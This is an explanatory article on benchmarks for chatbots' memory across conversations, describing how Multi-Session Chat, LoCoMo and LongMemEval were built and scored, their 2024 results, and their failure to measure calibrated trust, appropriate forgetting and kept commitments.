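# Benchmarks for multi-session conversational memory and what they fail to measure

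## How memory across conversations works and is tested

Multi-session conversational memory is a chatbot's ability to use, in one conversation, what its user said in earlier ones. A session is a single conversation, separated by time from the next one between the same parties. For example, someone who mentions a nut allergy on Monday and asks for a cake recipe on Friday would want the chatbot to take the allergy into account. Since the early 2020s, researchers have measured this ability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test material with a fixed way of scoring. The best known, Multi-Session Chat, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, mostly reward recall of stated facts. None of the three scores whether users trust the chatbot to the right degree, whether it keeps to what it agreed to do, or whether it drops information when it should. Tests from 2025 and 2026 measure some of these qualities.

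### Why a session starts blank

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. In training, the developer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, using an enormous body of writing, and the weights come to store general knowledge. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) contrasts this "parametric" memory with the text that a user supplies when using the model. Ordinary use doesn't change the weights, so the model itself keeps no trace of a conversation after it ends.

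Even within one conversation, a model's only record of earlier turns is the text included in the current request. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for software developers, describes each request to the model as "independent and stateless" and uses a knock-knock joke as an example. To get the punchline, the developer's program has to send the opening line, the model's "Who's there?" and the user's next word in a single request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* gives the same rule for Claude and adds that the earlier replies don't have to come from Claude, because developers can write them.

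(Both companies offer conveniences that hide the resending. They don't change much. Anthropic's stored threads, still in beta, expire five minutes after the last request, and OpenAI lets developers point to an earlier response by its reference number but still bills them for all the earlier text.)

A chat app does this bundling without showing the user, and it starts a new bundle when the user opens a new session. The new bundle includes material from earlier sessions only if other software adds it. That software, the memory system, stores material from past sessions and later supplies some of it to the model.

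### Three ways to supply a past

Everything the memory system supplies must fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, including the input, the model's reasoning and its reply. The simplest design puts the entire history in the window and leaves the model to find what is relevant. Researchers often compare more sophisticated designs against this one, which they call the full-context baseline.

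Context windows are now large enough to make this more practical than it sounds. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a maximum of one million tokens for the company's larger models. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) includes histories of 500 sessions totalling about 1.5 million tokens, or some 3,000 tokens a session. At that rate, one million tokens would hold around 330 sessions, less than a year of daily use. Anthropic also warns developers that accuracy and recall decline as the window fills, an effect it calls "context rot". *Always-On Agents* (2026) concludes that a long prompt cannot serve as durable memory, because a fact can be in the window and still be missing from the answer.

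Retrieval is more selective. The memory system splits past sessions into passages and stores them outside the model. When a new message arrives, the system searches the store and adds the few best matches to the prompt. The search usually relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to text so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. *Hindsight is 20/20* (Latimer, Boschi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the standard arrangement, in which an external layer feeds snippets to an "otherwise stateless model".

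How well a memory system works depends a good deal on how finely it divides conversations for storage. Latimer and colleagues give the example of two people discussing a name for something, which a careless system might break into five separate facts, one of them "Alice wanted something unique". That entry is nearly useless on its own. Storing whole sessions preserves the context but brings in a lot of irrelevant chatter. The search can also miss relevant passages, since the user's latest message is often a poor guide to what the system should look for. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks "Why did that crash?" when the useful passage is an error log from two sessions back, which may look nothing like the question.

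The remaining option is for a model to condense past sessions into a summary or a profile of the user, which the app places in front of each new conversation. ChatGPT has moved steadily in this direction. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, its memory began in April 2024 as a list of saved notes, which ChatGPT mostly wrote when given a strong cue such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". A year later, OpenAI added a background process that draws on past chats without such a cue. The version OpenAI released in June 2026 also revises its notes as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July is changed in August to say that the user went.

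Summaries lose details without any sign that something is missing, a problem Du calls summarization drift. Du illustrates it with an assistant that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week of rolling summaries, the oldest material has been compressed at least three times. An instruction from day one, "never call the production database directly", might survive the first round but disappear in a later one, because compression tends to drop details that were mentioned only once. The example is invented, though Du reports that similar failures have occurred in deployed chatbots and coding assistants.

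Commercial assistants combine these methods. *Learning to Remember* (Han, Yu and colleagues, 2026) argues that memory requires more than a retriever or a large context window, because a system must also decide what to store, when to update it, how to resolve conflicts between old and new information, and how to delete information.

### What users can see and delete

In 2026, the large assistants let users see much of what they store. ChatGPT shows a written summary that users can correct by typing into it, although the summary leaves some things out, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*. Since August 2026, Claude has kept its memory as short files sorted by topic. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, users can read, edit or delete each file, and Claude stores nothing about health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the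 user turns that on. For Gemini, Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* describes a list of saved items with edit and delete buttons.

Google also lets people import their memories from a rival assistant. In the procedure described in *Make the switch* (Sanglaji, 2026), the user asks the old assistant to summarise what it has stored about them, then copies the reply into Gemini. This works because such a profile is ordinary text.

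Deletion is messier than viewing, because the same fact tends to live in several places:

- In ChatGPT, deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory saved from it, so the user has to remove both. There is also an option labelled "Don't mention this again", which reduces later references to a subject and deletes nothing at the source.
- In Claude, Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says that memory entries outlive the conversation that produced them until the user deletes them too. Under the previous design, which some business customers still have, deleting a conversation did remove it from the summary.
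- In Gemini, a fact that came from a connected app such as Gmail takes two steps, deleting every chat that contains it and disconnecting the app. Google explains that either step alone leaves Gemini a way back to the information.

Sriram Subramanya, a software executive quoted in Kumari's *AI memory explained* (Business Standard, July 2026), says that users can rarely verify whether any of this reaches every copy.

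### How a memory test works

A memory test consists of a history, a probe, a reference answer and a scoring rule. Suppose the history is ten sessions between a user and an assistant, and in the third the user mentions signing up for a Thursday evening pottery class. The probe, given after the tenth session, is "Which class did I sign up for?" The reference answer is "the Thursday evening pottery class". The scoring rule assigns a number to how closely the system's answer matches the reference answer. Wu and colleagues write this arrangement as (S, q, t, a), where S is the series of dated sessions, q the question, t the date of the question, and a the answer, which can also be a description of what a good reply would contain.

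A recall benchmark scores answers to questions about facts in a conversation history. Some tests instead stop a real or staged conversation partway and use what the human speaker wrote next as the reference.

Perplexity suits that second format because it measures how well the model predicts the human's actual words. For a reply of N tokens, to which the model gave probabilities p₁ to p_N, perplexity is exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ), and lower is better. If the reply has two tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. If perplexity falls when the model also receives the earlier sessions, those sessions helped it predict the reply.

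Token-overlap F1 compares the words of two short answers, the system's and the reference. The usual version follows *SQuAD* (2016), a reading-comprehension test on Wikipedia articles, which treats each answer as an unordered bag of words and ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the". *BOS Summary* (2026) defines precision, P, as the number of shared words divided by the length of the system's answer, and recall, R, as the same number divided by the length of the reference. F1 is then 2PR / (P + R).

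Suppose the system answers, "You picked the pottery class on Thursday." Without the article, the answer has six words, and the reference has four. They share "pottery", "class" and "Thursday", so precision (P) is 3/6 = 0.5, recall (R) is 3/4 = 0.75, and F1 = (2 × 0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 + 0.75) = 0.6.

That answer is correct but scores 0.6. The wrong answer "the Tuesday evening pottery class" scores 0.75 because it shares three of its four words with the reference.

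Retrieval recall at k, usually written recall@k, is the share of the relevant passages that appear among the top k results. It measures only the search step, not the answer. If the answer depends on two past sessions and the system's five best matches include one of them, recall@5 is 0.5. Testers can compute it only when the system exposes its search results and somebody has marked where the evidence is. Du's criticism of retrieval scores in general also applies here, since finding the right passage does not guarantee that the model uses it properly.

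An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether an answer meets a scoring rule. It typically receives the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, and returns a verdict. LLM judge accuracy is the share of answers the judge accepts. Given the two pottery answers above, a competent judge accepts Thursday and rejects Tuesday, for an accuracy of 50%. The name is a little misleading because the figure measures the system under test, not how often the judge agrees with human graders. Wu and colleagues checked that agreement separately, using human experts.

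### Trust, forgetting and keeping commitments

All four rules compare the system's output with a reference, which may be a sentence somebody wrote, a passage somebody marked or a description of a good answer. The three qualities that the classic benchmarks leave unscored are hard to score this way.

Trust here means calibrated trust, in which the user's reliance on the system matches how reliable it is for the matter at hand. Theories of trust include more than this. Suppose an assistant recalls household details well but is unreliable with numbers. A user who accepts its answer about which paint they chose for the hall, but reads the label before accepting its answer about a dose of medicine, trusts it about the right amount. Another user may check nothing, and a third may check everything. The assistant could give all three users the same answers, and its benchmark score would then be the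 same too.

Appropriate forgetting means no longer storing or using information because it is out of date, the user withdrew it, or it does not belong in the present context. Du gives the example of an assistant that sends a birthday card to the user's former partner at an old address. The assistant's recall is accurate in the narrow sense, since the name, date and address were all correct once. An assistant can also stop using information while still storing it, as with ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" option. This may satisfy a user who only wants to stop hearing about a subject, but it does not satisfy one who wants the information deleted.

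Consistency of commitments means that the assistant keeps the commitments it has made. A commitment is a promise the assistant makes to someone to do or not do something, and it holds until the assistant fulfills it, the person releases the assistant from it, or it expires. A standing agreement is a closely related idea. It is an instruction or understanding about how the assistant should behave in later sessions. Suppose a student tells the assistant on Monday, "With my Spanish homework, only ever give me hints," and the assistant agrees. On Thursday, in a new session, the student pastes in an exercise and writes, "I'm stuck on number four." Under the agreement, the assistant should give a hint rather than the answer.

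An assistant might agree on Monday to give a user only hints on Spanish homework. A recall benchmark would test this with the question "What did we agree about my Spanish homework?" and give full marks for "only hints". The same assistant might answer correctly and still print the solution to exercise four on Thursday, when it has to act on the agreement without being asked about it. Methods that supply information from past conversations have particular trouble with this. A search that starts from a Spanish exercise is likely to return other Spanish exercises, and a summary is likely to omit a one-line agreement.

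Conversely, an assistant whose profile of the student contains only "prefers hints" could keep the agreement for months but fail a question about when they made it. If the student writes in June, "Exams are over, just give me the answers," the agreement has ended, and an assistant that kept giving hints would be wrong.

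## Role-played human conversations: Multi-Session Chat

Multi-Session Chat (MSC) is the oldest of the three classic tests. Xu, Szlam and Weston, of Facebook AI Research, introduced it in *Beyond Goldfish Memory* (2021), when chatbots were usually trained on single conversations of 2 to 15 turns. Chatbots then couldn't have used much more. Facebook's BlenderBot, among the best at the time, read only the latest 128 tokens, while the history in MSC averages 1,614 tokens. People's long-running conversations on messaging apps are private, so the researchers paid online workers to act some out.

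### Building the conversations

Each worker played a character described by a persona, a few sentences of invented biography such as "I have six cats". (LoCoMo later reused these personas for its generated speakers.) Xu and colleagues took the first session from PersonaChat, a 2018 dataset of conversations in which pairs of strangers get to know each other. They concede that these conversations are rarely more than superficial because the speakers have too few turns to discuss anything deeply.

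For each session after the first, the researchers drew a random gap of one to seven hours or one to seven days. They then asked two workers to pretend that this much time had passed and to chat "as if you were catching up since last time you two spoke". The real gap didn't have to match, and the next session could start at any time. Each session has at most 14 messages. The longest conversations, which the researchers kept for validation and testing, have five sessions and about 66 messages in total.

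Between sessions, workers on a separate task summarized the important points about each character. The next pair, who were not necessarily the same two people, could see these notes and the earlier transcripts. The researchers judged it infeasible to reunite the same pairs over a long period because crowdwork jobs last a few minutes. In the conference version of the paper, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2022) report that more than 1,000 workers took part over about six months.

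This means that the continuing relationships in MSC are between characters, not the people playing them. Suppose that in session two Dana is nervous about a job interview, and Luis promises to ask how it went. In session three, Luis may be played by someone new who read about the interview a minute ago. If Luis asks about it, the transcript looks like one friend remembering another. But nobody is let down if he doesn't ask, since there was no interview and the person who played Dana has probably gone. Because nobody in the dataset depends on anybody else, it provides no evidence about whether trust grew or was deserved.

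The quality rules also favoured memory that was consistent and not repetitive. Workers reported partners who contradicted or repeated what had been said earlier, and the researchers blocked workers who were reported often. This made the characters coherent, but it also made MSC a record of how people think acquaintances sound when they catch up. Such a record is useful for training a chatbot, but it differs from how a relationship develops.

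### Predicting what the human wrote

The first evaluation used perplexity, with the workers' own messages as the reference. Xu and colleagues trained a version of BlenderBot further on MSC and varied how much of the past it received. Lower figures are better:

| What the model received | Session 2, all messages | Session 2, opening message |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier session | 9.46 | 9.96 |
| Earlier transcript | 9.18 | 7.55 |
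| Human-written notes | 9.04 | 6.98 |

The paper describes the gain on opening messages as around two points, but in its detailed results the gain from transcripts was closer to two and a half in every session from the second to the fifth. Over whole sessions, the gain was only 0.2 to 0.3 points. In the second session, the transcript raised the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave each token from about 10% to 13% on opening messages, and from 10.6% to 10.9% over the whole session.

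The openings stand out because workers did most of their catching up there. "How did the interview go?" is hard to predict if the model's input doesn't mention the interview. Dana's answer is much easier to predict, and by the fifth message most lines reply to the line before, which is already in the input.

The score therefore rewards guessing what one particular worker would type. If Luis asked about the interview, a model that expected a question about Dana's sick dog loses points, even if the dog was in the notes and Dana would have preferred to talk about it. The score also doesn't account for whether the human behaved well. If Dana had asked Luis not to bring up her divorce and the next worker to play Luis brought it up, a model that predicted this would score higher than one that didn't.

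Two smaller results suggest that the simulated passage of time contributed little. Removing information about how long ago the last session took place changed perplexity on session openings by at most 0.03, so whether two hours or six days had supposedly passed made almost no difference to what the workers wrote. A model trained only on first sessions had a perplexity of 11.4 on second sessions. Adding second sessions to the training data lowered this to 9.21, and adding third and fourth sessions lowered it only to 9.02. Perhaps a fourth conversation between these characters reads much like a second, but diminishing returns from extra data would produce the same pattern, and there were far fewer fourth sessions to learn from.

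### Live chats with the models

In the second evaluation, each worker took on a persona, read a summary of four earlier sessions and talked to a model as if starting the fifth. After each of the model's replies, the worker marked whether it was engaging and whether it referred to something from before. After 15 messages, the worker rated how engaging the model had been, out of 5. Each model gave roughly 650 to 670 replies, which comes to about 80 conversations.

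The most successful models had a summary memory. After each turn, one component recorded any new fact worth keeping. Before each reply, a second component searched these notes and used the best matches. The RAG and FiD-RAG versions differed in how they combined the search results with the conversation.

| Model | Refers to its own earlier topics | Refers to partner's earlier topics | Engaging replies | Final rating |
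|---|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 19.9% | 14.5% | 53.0% | 3.14 |
| Trained on MSC, reads 1,024 tokens | 15.0% | 22.5% | 54.2% | 3.47 |
| Summary memory (RAG) | 19.6% | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.65 |
| Summary memory (FiD-RAG) | 24.2% | 26.4% | 59.3% | 3.68 |

In the headline comparison, the RAG version referred to its partner's topics more often than BlenderBot (33.8% against 14.5%) and got a higher rating (3.65 against 3.14). This overstates the effect of the summary memory, because the RAG version had also trained on MSC and could read more text. Its rating was only 0.18 higher, rather than 0.51, than that of the model with both of those advantages but no summary memory. Xu and colleagues think these references are probably an important reason for the higher ratings. That is plausible across the whole table, but the FiD-RAG version made noticeably fewer of them than the RAG version and got a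 marginally higher rating.

The study measured more than recall. Nobody asked the bot about earlier sessions, so it had to bring up the six cats unprompted and in a way that suited the conversation. Counting the bot's references to its own earlier topics also gives some indication of whether it remains the same character across sessions. However, a bot that mentioned its job as a nurse in every session would do well on this count even if its manner had changed completely.

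The boxes are imprecise in other ways. The one for the partner's topics reads "what YOU mentioned last time", but the worker had mentioned nothing and had only read a summary. BlenderBot had a context of only 128 tokens, so its 14.5% presumably includes some lucky hits and some topics that the worker raised first. There is also no box for a reference that the worker would rather not have heard. The paper treats forgetting purely as a defect, and recommends its retrieval models for having "a memory that essentially never forgets the conversation".

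An engagingness rating can't measure calibrated trust either. That would require someone to rely on the bot for something and then find out whether it was right. These workers had nothing at stake and left after 15 messages. They could enjoy talking to a bot whose advice they would never follow, or give a high rating to one that invented a shared memory, if the summary didn't let them catch it. The rating is good evidence that people found a bot with a memory more pleasant to talk to for a few minutes.

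### Adding relationships and longer gaps

MSC's characters have no stated relationship and never go more than a week without talking. In 2023, two datasets tried to fix this.

Jang, Boo and Kim (2023) had ChatGPT write the 200,000 conversations in *Conversation Chronicles*. Each has five sessions, with gaps of a few hours to a couple of years between them. ChatGPT also chose which of ten relationships best suited each storyline. A third of the pairs are classmates and a quarter are neighbours, with smaller numbers of others, such as spouses, doctors and patients, and bosses and employees.

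Each conversation has a relationship label, such as husband and wife, that the speakers' dialogue has to match. Human evaluators rated this match 4.40 out of 5 on average. The score doesn't measure whether the speakers treated each other well or kept their word. In one sample chat with ReBot, the model that Jang and colleagues trained on this data, one neighbour promises to report back on a new restaurant, but none of their criteria covers whether the neighbour does so.

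The "memorability" score starts at 3 out of 5 if the speakers don't contradict earlier sessions, and evaluators raise it for each correct recollection. A bot that sensibly doesn't bring up earlier sessions therefore can't score above 3.

In *Mind the Gap Between Conversations for Improved Long-Term Dialogue Generation*, Zhang, Naradowsky and Miyao (2023) criticize MSC because it changes workers between sessions and many of its sessions simply continue where the last one stopped. For their own human-written dataset, GapChat, they paired two workers and gave each a timeline of invented events with realistic durations, such as a four-day cookery course or a year of thesis writing. After at least 20 messages, either worker could click a button to jump ahead by ten minutes to a year, and both then received updates on their events. GapChat has 650 of these conversations. Keeping the same pair throughout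 is an improvement on MSC, but the passage of time is still simulated.

GapChat adds a reason not to mention an event, which is that little has changed since the last session. For example, asking how a thesis is going two hours after someone started it is a bit silly. Zhang and colleagues checked 60 pairs of consecutive sessions to see whether a model avoided events that had made no significant progress. A model given labels showing each event's progress chose suitably in 46 pairs, compared with 17 for a similar model given no information about time. This is an early and narrow measure of restraint, since lack of news is the only reason it covers for not mentioning something.

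The researchers also asked people which of two chatbots "cares more" about the other speaker's daily events, which comes closer to measuring the relationship than anything in MSC. But these people were reading transcripts of two models talking to each other, and the researchers averaged the answer into a score for informativeness.

### How researchers use it in 2026

Recent papers still use MSC, but they don't always describe its conversations accurately. Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, test a memory system on MSC, Conversation Chronicles and GapChat, and describe all three as "authentic human-to-human interactions". However, ChatGPT wrote Conversation Chronicles, and the people in MSC and GapChat were following invented biographies or timelines. *G-Long* (2026) uses GPT-4o to judge replies in the fifth session, and the judge's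 instructions call the two speakers "User" and "Assistant", although MSC's speakers were equals making small talk.

Ke and colleagues score replies partly by their overlap with what the human wrote. On BLEU-4, which counts matching runs of up to four words, their system gets 1.13 out of 100 on MSC, and 1.05 without the component that decides what to remember. A difference that small is hard to interpret when nearly all replies score badly on the measure. Jang and colleagues had avoided such measures in their own evaluation because a conversation usually allows many suitable replies. Ke and colleagues also use human comparisons and an LLM judge for qualities such as engagingness and consistency.

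Other researchers have turned MSC into a recall benchmark. *DiaLong* (2026) calls the dialogues "somewhat artificial" and has GPT-4 lengthen each session to about 1,000 tokens, then attaches true and false facts to test what a model remembers. *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026) uses 50 MSC conversations and identifies the relevant past session for each of 104 questions by shared words. An embedding search reached a recall@5 of 0.864, compared with 0.644 for keeping the 16 most recent turns. But the better search didn't lead to better answers. Token-overlap F1 was 0.177 with the search and 0.186 with the recent turns.

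## Generated histories with questions: LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Language models wrote most of the conversation history in LoCoMo and LongMemEval, both from 2024, and both test memory mainly through questions with right answers. In *Mnemon*, Wang (2026) calls them the standard benchmarks for long conversations. Developers of memory systems probably cite them so often partly because grading an answer such as "Paris" is much easier than judging how well a chatbot caught up with a friend.

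### Writing LoCoMo's conversations

For *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) wanted conversations that continued for months, whereas earlier datasets stopped at five short sessions. Collecting real conversations that long raises legal and practical problems, so they had two model-driven speakers talk to each other and asked people to correct the result.

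GPT-3.5-turbo expanded a four- or five-sentence persona from MSC into a fuller description of each speaker, with details such as a name, age, habits, goals and relationships. Another model wrote up to 25 events covering 6 to 12 months of the speaker's life. Maharana and colleagues call this timeline a temporal event graph because the events have dates and some cause others. In their example, a speaker called Nate gets a dog, which leads to a playdate with the neighbour's dog. The model wrote three events at a time, with the earlier ones in its prompt, so that later events could follow from them.

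The speakers then chatted, one session at a time. For each message, the model playing Nate received his persona, a summary of earlier sessions, notes on relevant earlier turns, the current session so far and any events on his timeline dated since the previous session. If Nate and his friend Joanna talk on 5 March and 20 March, and Nate gets the dog on 10 March, his prompt on the 20th includes the dog and he will probably mention it. The speakers could also share pictures, which the software found by turning a caption into keywords for a web search.

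The speakers therefore had their own memory system, which used both a summary and a search, and it made mistakes. Human annotators removed contradictions between distant sessions and checked the conversations against the timelines. They edited nearly 15% of the turns and removed or replaced about 19% of the images.

The finished dataset has ten conversations. They average 588 turns, 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens each, more than ten times the length of a conversation in MSC. As in MSC, the speakers are equals with their own lives, and neither is an assistant. The chatbot being tested reads the conversation as an outsider, so no question can be about something the chatbot itself said or agreed to do.

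### LoCoMo's three tasks

The best-known task is question answering. The benchmark has 1,986 questions, of which *EvalMem* (2026) counts 1,540 as answerable and 446 as negative. The table shows the number of questions of each type, from Wang and *EvalMem*, and the 2024 token-overlap F1 scores of humans and GPT-4-turbo, the best model Maharana and colleagues tested.

| Question type | Questions | What the answer requires | Humans | GPT-4-turbo |
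|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hop | 841 | A fact from one session | 95.1 | 72.3 |
| Multi-hop | 282 | Facts from several sessions | 85.8 | 51.5 |
| Temporal | 321 | Reasoning about dates and times | 92.6 | 51.4 |
| Open-domain | 96 | A fact from the conversation plus general knowledge | 75.4 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial | 446 | Seeing that the conversation gives no answer | 89.4 | 15.7 |
| Overall | 1,986 | | 87.9 | 51.6 |

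An adversarial question is meant to trick the model into giving an answer the conversation doesn't support. If Nate has a new dog and Joanna is allergic to pets, the question might be "What did Joanna call her new dog?" The correct response is that the conversation doesn't mention Joanna having a dog.

F1 gives a correct answer a lower score when its wording differs from the reference answer, as in the pottery example. To limit this, Maharana and colleagues took the reference answers directly from the conversations where they could and told the models to copy the original wording. They also marked the turns containing each answer, which are needed to compute recall@k.

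In the second task, event summarization, a model summarizes what happened to a speaker during a given period. The reference is the hidden timeline used to generate the conversation. The scoring method, an adaptation of FactScore, splits both texts into small factual claims and compares them. GPT-4-turbo again did best. About 52% of the claims in its summaries matched the timeline, and the summaries covered about 47% of the timeline's claims. Models left out events, invented details, took jokes literally, attributed events to the wrong speaker and treated trivial remarks as important.

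The third task is to continue the conversation, including its pictures, and is scored on how close the continuation is to the original. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a speaker who has recently been injured and should talk about recovery rather than adventures. They trained three versions of a small model that handles both text and images. The version given retrieved notes about the speakers as well as the preceding turns did better than the one given only the preceding turns. This task comes closest of the three to testing whether a character stays the same over time, but like MSC's perplexity test, it treats one continuation as the right one. The 2026 LoCoMo scores below all come from the question-answering task.

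### Reading more and inventing more

In the 2024 results, models that could read more of the conversation scored higher on single-hop questions but lower on adversarial ones. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 23.8 on single-hop questions and 34.8 on adversarial ones when it could read 4,000 tokens, and 52.6 and 14.8 when it could read 16,000. Claude 3 Sonnet, which could read the whole conversation, scored 70.7 and 2.5.

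A version of Llama 3 that could read only 4,000 tokens got the best adversarial score, 80.0, but scored 17.0 on single-hop questions. It presumably often answered "not mentioned", which is correct for adversarial questions. A model given the whole conversation can nearly always find something that resembles an answer, such as the name of Nate's dog. Maharana and colleagues found that the long-context models were especially prone to attributing one speaker's experiences to the other.

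The adversarial questions make up more than a fifth of the total, and excluding them would raise GPT-4-turbo's weighted average from 51.6 to 62.0. Recent results usually leave these questions out, so 62.0 is the fairer baseline for comparison.

Whether retrieval helped GPT-3.5-turbo depended on the form of the stored material. Maharana and colleagues stored each conversation in three forms, as raw turns, short statements about the speakers ("observations") and session summaries. With the five best-matching observations in its prompt, the model scored 43.3 overall, compared with 35.9 when it read up to 16,000 tokens of conversation. Raw turns reached 41.0 at best. Summaries scored no more than 32.0, even though recall@10 for the right session's summary was 84.7%. The search usually found the right summary, but the summary probably no longer contained the detail needed to answer the question.

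### Hiding the evidence in LongMemEval

Wu and colleagues thought conversations between two people were a poor model of how people use an assistant. Users ask for help with a CV or a camera and reveal things about themselves along the way. LoCoMo also had no questions about what an assistant had said earlier, or about facts that had since changed. LongMemEval includes both kinds. Its 500 questions cover five abilities: information extraction, multi-session reasoning, temporal reasoning, knowledge updates and abstention (declining to answer when the history doesn't contain the answer).

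There are seven question types, because information extraction includes three of them. The examples come from Wu and colleagues, and the counts from Wang:

| Question type | Questions | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single session, user | 70 | How long is my commute? | 45 minutes each way |
| Single session, assistant | 56 | Which romantic restaurant in Rome did you recommend? | Roscioli |
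| Single session, preference | 30 | Can you suggest accessories for my photography setup? | Suggestions that suit a Sony camera |
| Multi-session | 133 | How many musical instruments do I own? | Four |
| Temporal reasoning | 133 | How many months since I last visited a museum with a friend? | Five |
| Knowledge update | 78 | Where was my most recent family trip? | Paris |
| Abstention | 30, already counted above | How many fish are in my 30-gallon tank? | You never mentioned such a tank |

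LongMemEval starts from a list of 164 user attributes, such as occupation, pets and travel habits. For each attribute, a model wrote a paragraph about an imaginary user's life and proposed questions based on it. This produced about 1,000 questions of each type, but most were too simple, and about 5% remained after human experts filtered and rewrote them.

The experts then broke each answer down into evidence statements. For example, the answer to "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" is 50, which follows from two statements: the user works 40 hours a week on average, and the figure rises by 10 in peak season. Each statement goes into a different session, so a system must find both to work out the answer.

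To write such a session, the researchers had one model play the user and another the assistant. They instructed the first to mention the statement indirectly. For instance, a user who has bought a car asks about car insurance rather than announcing the purchase. In the peak-season session, the user wants help with a CV and mentions the extra hours as evidence of adaptability. Experts checked every session and edited about 70% of them, often to make dates sound less formal. The dataset took around 400 hours of human work.

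In the final step, software mixes each question's evidence sessions with unrelated ones and assigns every session a date. Half of the unrelated sessions are simulated chats about other attributes that don't conflict with the answer, and the other half come from two public collections of chatbot conversations. Wu and colleagues compare the task to finding a needle in a haystack, though the evidence for a question can be spread across up to six sessions. LongMemEval-S has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens per question, while LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens.

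### One knowledge-update question, from history to score

For example, the question about the family trip has the reference answer "Paris" and two pieces of evidence. In one session, the user is planning a holiday and recalls snorkelling on a family trip to Hawaii "last month". In a later session, the user brings up Paris and adds, "we just went there as a family last week".

Suppose the software dates the first session 3 May, the second 20 May and the question 27 May. Around 48 other sessions, on topics such as recipes and spreadsheets, fill out the history. The memory system receives all the sessions in order and stores whatever it is designed to store. The user then opens a new session and asks, "Where did I go on my most recent family trip?"

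A search for these words could easily rank the Hawaii message first, because it contains the phrase "family trip". To answer correctly, the system also needs the Paris session, and it has to work out from the session dates that "last week" means the middle of May and "last month" means April. A system that had saved "went to Paris last week" without a date would have trouble doing this.

The judge, GPT-4o, then accepts or rejects the system's response. It has separate instructions for several question types. For knowledge updates, a response may include old information as long as the updated answer is the right one:

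- "Paris" passes.
- "Hawaii" fails.
- "You went to Hawaii in April, but your latest trip was to Paris" passes.
- "You've been to Hawaii and Paris" is a borderline case, because it contains the answer without choosing it.

This question accounts for 0.2 percentage points of the overall score and about 1.3 points of the knowledge-update score.

Retrieval has its own score, Recall@5, which is 0.5 whether the search finds only the Paris session or only the Hawaii one, but the system can answer correctly only if it finds the Paris session.

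The system can pass and still remember Hawaii. The user did go there, and might ask about it tomorrow. A knowledge-update score therefore shows how often a system picks the current fact over an older one, and a system could get full marks without ever deleting anything. Wu and colleagues warn in their ethics statement that the lack of a way to delete memories could make a system less trustworthy, but none of the seven question types involves a request to delete something.

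The judge also accepts counts of days, weeks or months that are off by one, and personalized recommendations that use the user's information correctly, even if they don't meet every point in the rubric. Wu and colleagues compared GPT-4o's verdicts with those of human experts and found at least 97% agreement on average. The lowest agreement was 27 out of 30, once for preference questions and once for abstention.

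### How assistants did in 2024

In August 2024, Wu and colleagues tested the memory of two commercial products, ChatGPT and the chatbot platform Coze. The memory features worked only through the products' websites, so people had to type in every message by hand. The test was therefore much smaller, with 97 questions and histories of only three to six sessions. It left out abstention and some temporal questions. It also left out questions about what the assistant had said, because neither product stored its own statements.

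Given the whole history as text, GPT-4o answered 91.8% of the questions correctly. ChatGPT, using the same model and its own memory, answered 57.7% correctly, and Coze answered 33.0%. ChatGPT did better with the smaller GPT-4o-mini, at 71.1%.

The two products failed in different ways. Coze often didn't save facts that the user mentioned only in passing. ChatGPT usually saved them at once, but then altered or lost them as it compressed its notes during later sessions. This is the summarization drift that Du illustrates with an invented example, here observed in a popular product after half a dozen conversations at most. (OpenAI has since redesigned ChatGPT's memory, so the figures are history.)

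Giving a model the entire history also worked poorly when the history was long. GPT-4o scored 92.4% with only the evidence sessions in its prompt, but 64.0% with the full 115,000-token history in LongMemEval-S. The largest Llama 3.1 model in the comparison fell from 84.8% to 28.6%.

Wu and colleagues then used the longer histories of LongMemEval-M to compare ways of building a memory system. Four findings stand out:

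- **Size of the stored pieces.** Storing single exchanges (a user message and its reply) worked better than storing whole sessions when GPT-4o wrote the answers. Replacing the text with extracted facts lost too much detail, except on multi-session questions, where short uniform facts were easier to combine.
- **Search labels.** The best design kept the original exchange and attached the extracted facts to it as an extra label for the search. Recall@5 rose from 0.582 to 0.644, and GPT-4o's accuracy with five results rose from 61.5% to 65.7%.
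- **Dates.** For questions such as "Which airline did I fly with the most in March and April?", a model can first work out the period and exclude everything outside it. This improved recall when GPT-4o did it. A small Llama model often made up a period for questions that didn't have one, and so excluded the evidence.
- **Reading.** Even when the prompt contained exactly the right sessions, GPT-4o's accuracy varied by up to ten points depending on how the researchers presented them. It did best when it first took notes on each item and then reasoned from the notes.

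The errors also reflected the last finding. With the best design, 40% to 50% of the wrong answers came after the search had found the right material. A LongMemEval score therefore partly measures how well the answering model reasons, and answering models have improved a lot since 2024.

### Scores in late 2026

The top published scores on both tests are now above 90%. These scores are the percentage of answers that an LLM judge marks correct, and on LoCoMo they usually cover only the 1,540 answerable questions. They aren't comparable to the F1 of 51.6 from 2024, or even to the 62.0 without adversarial questions, because a judge accepts correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer.

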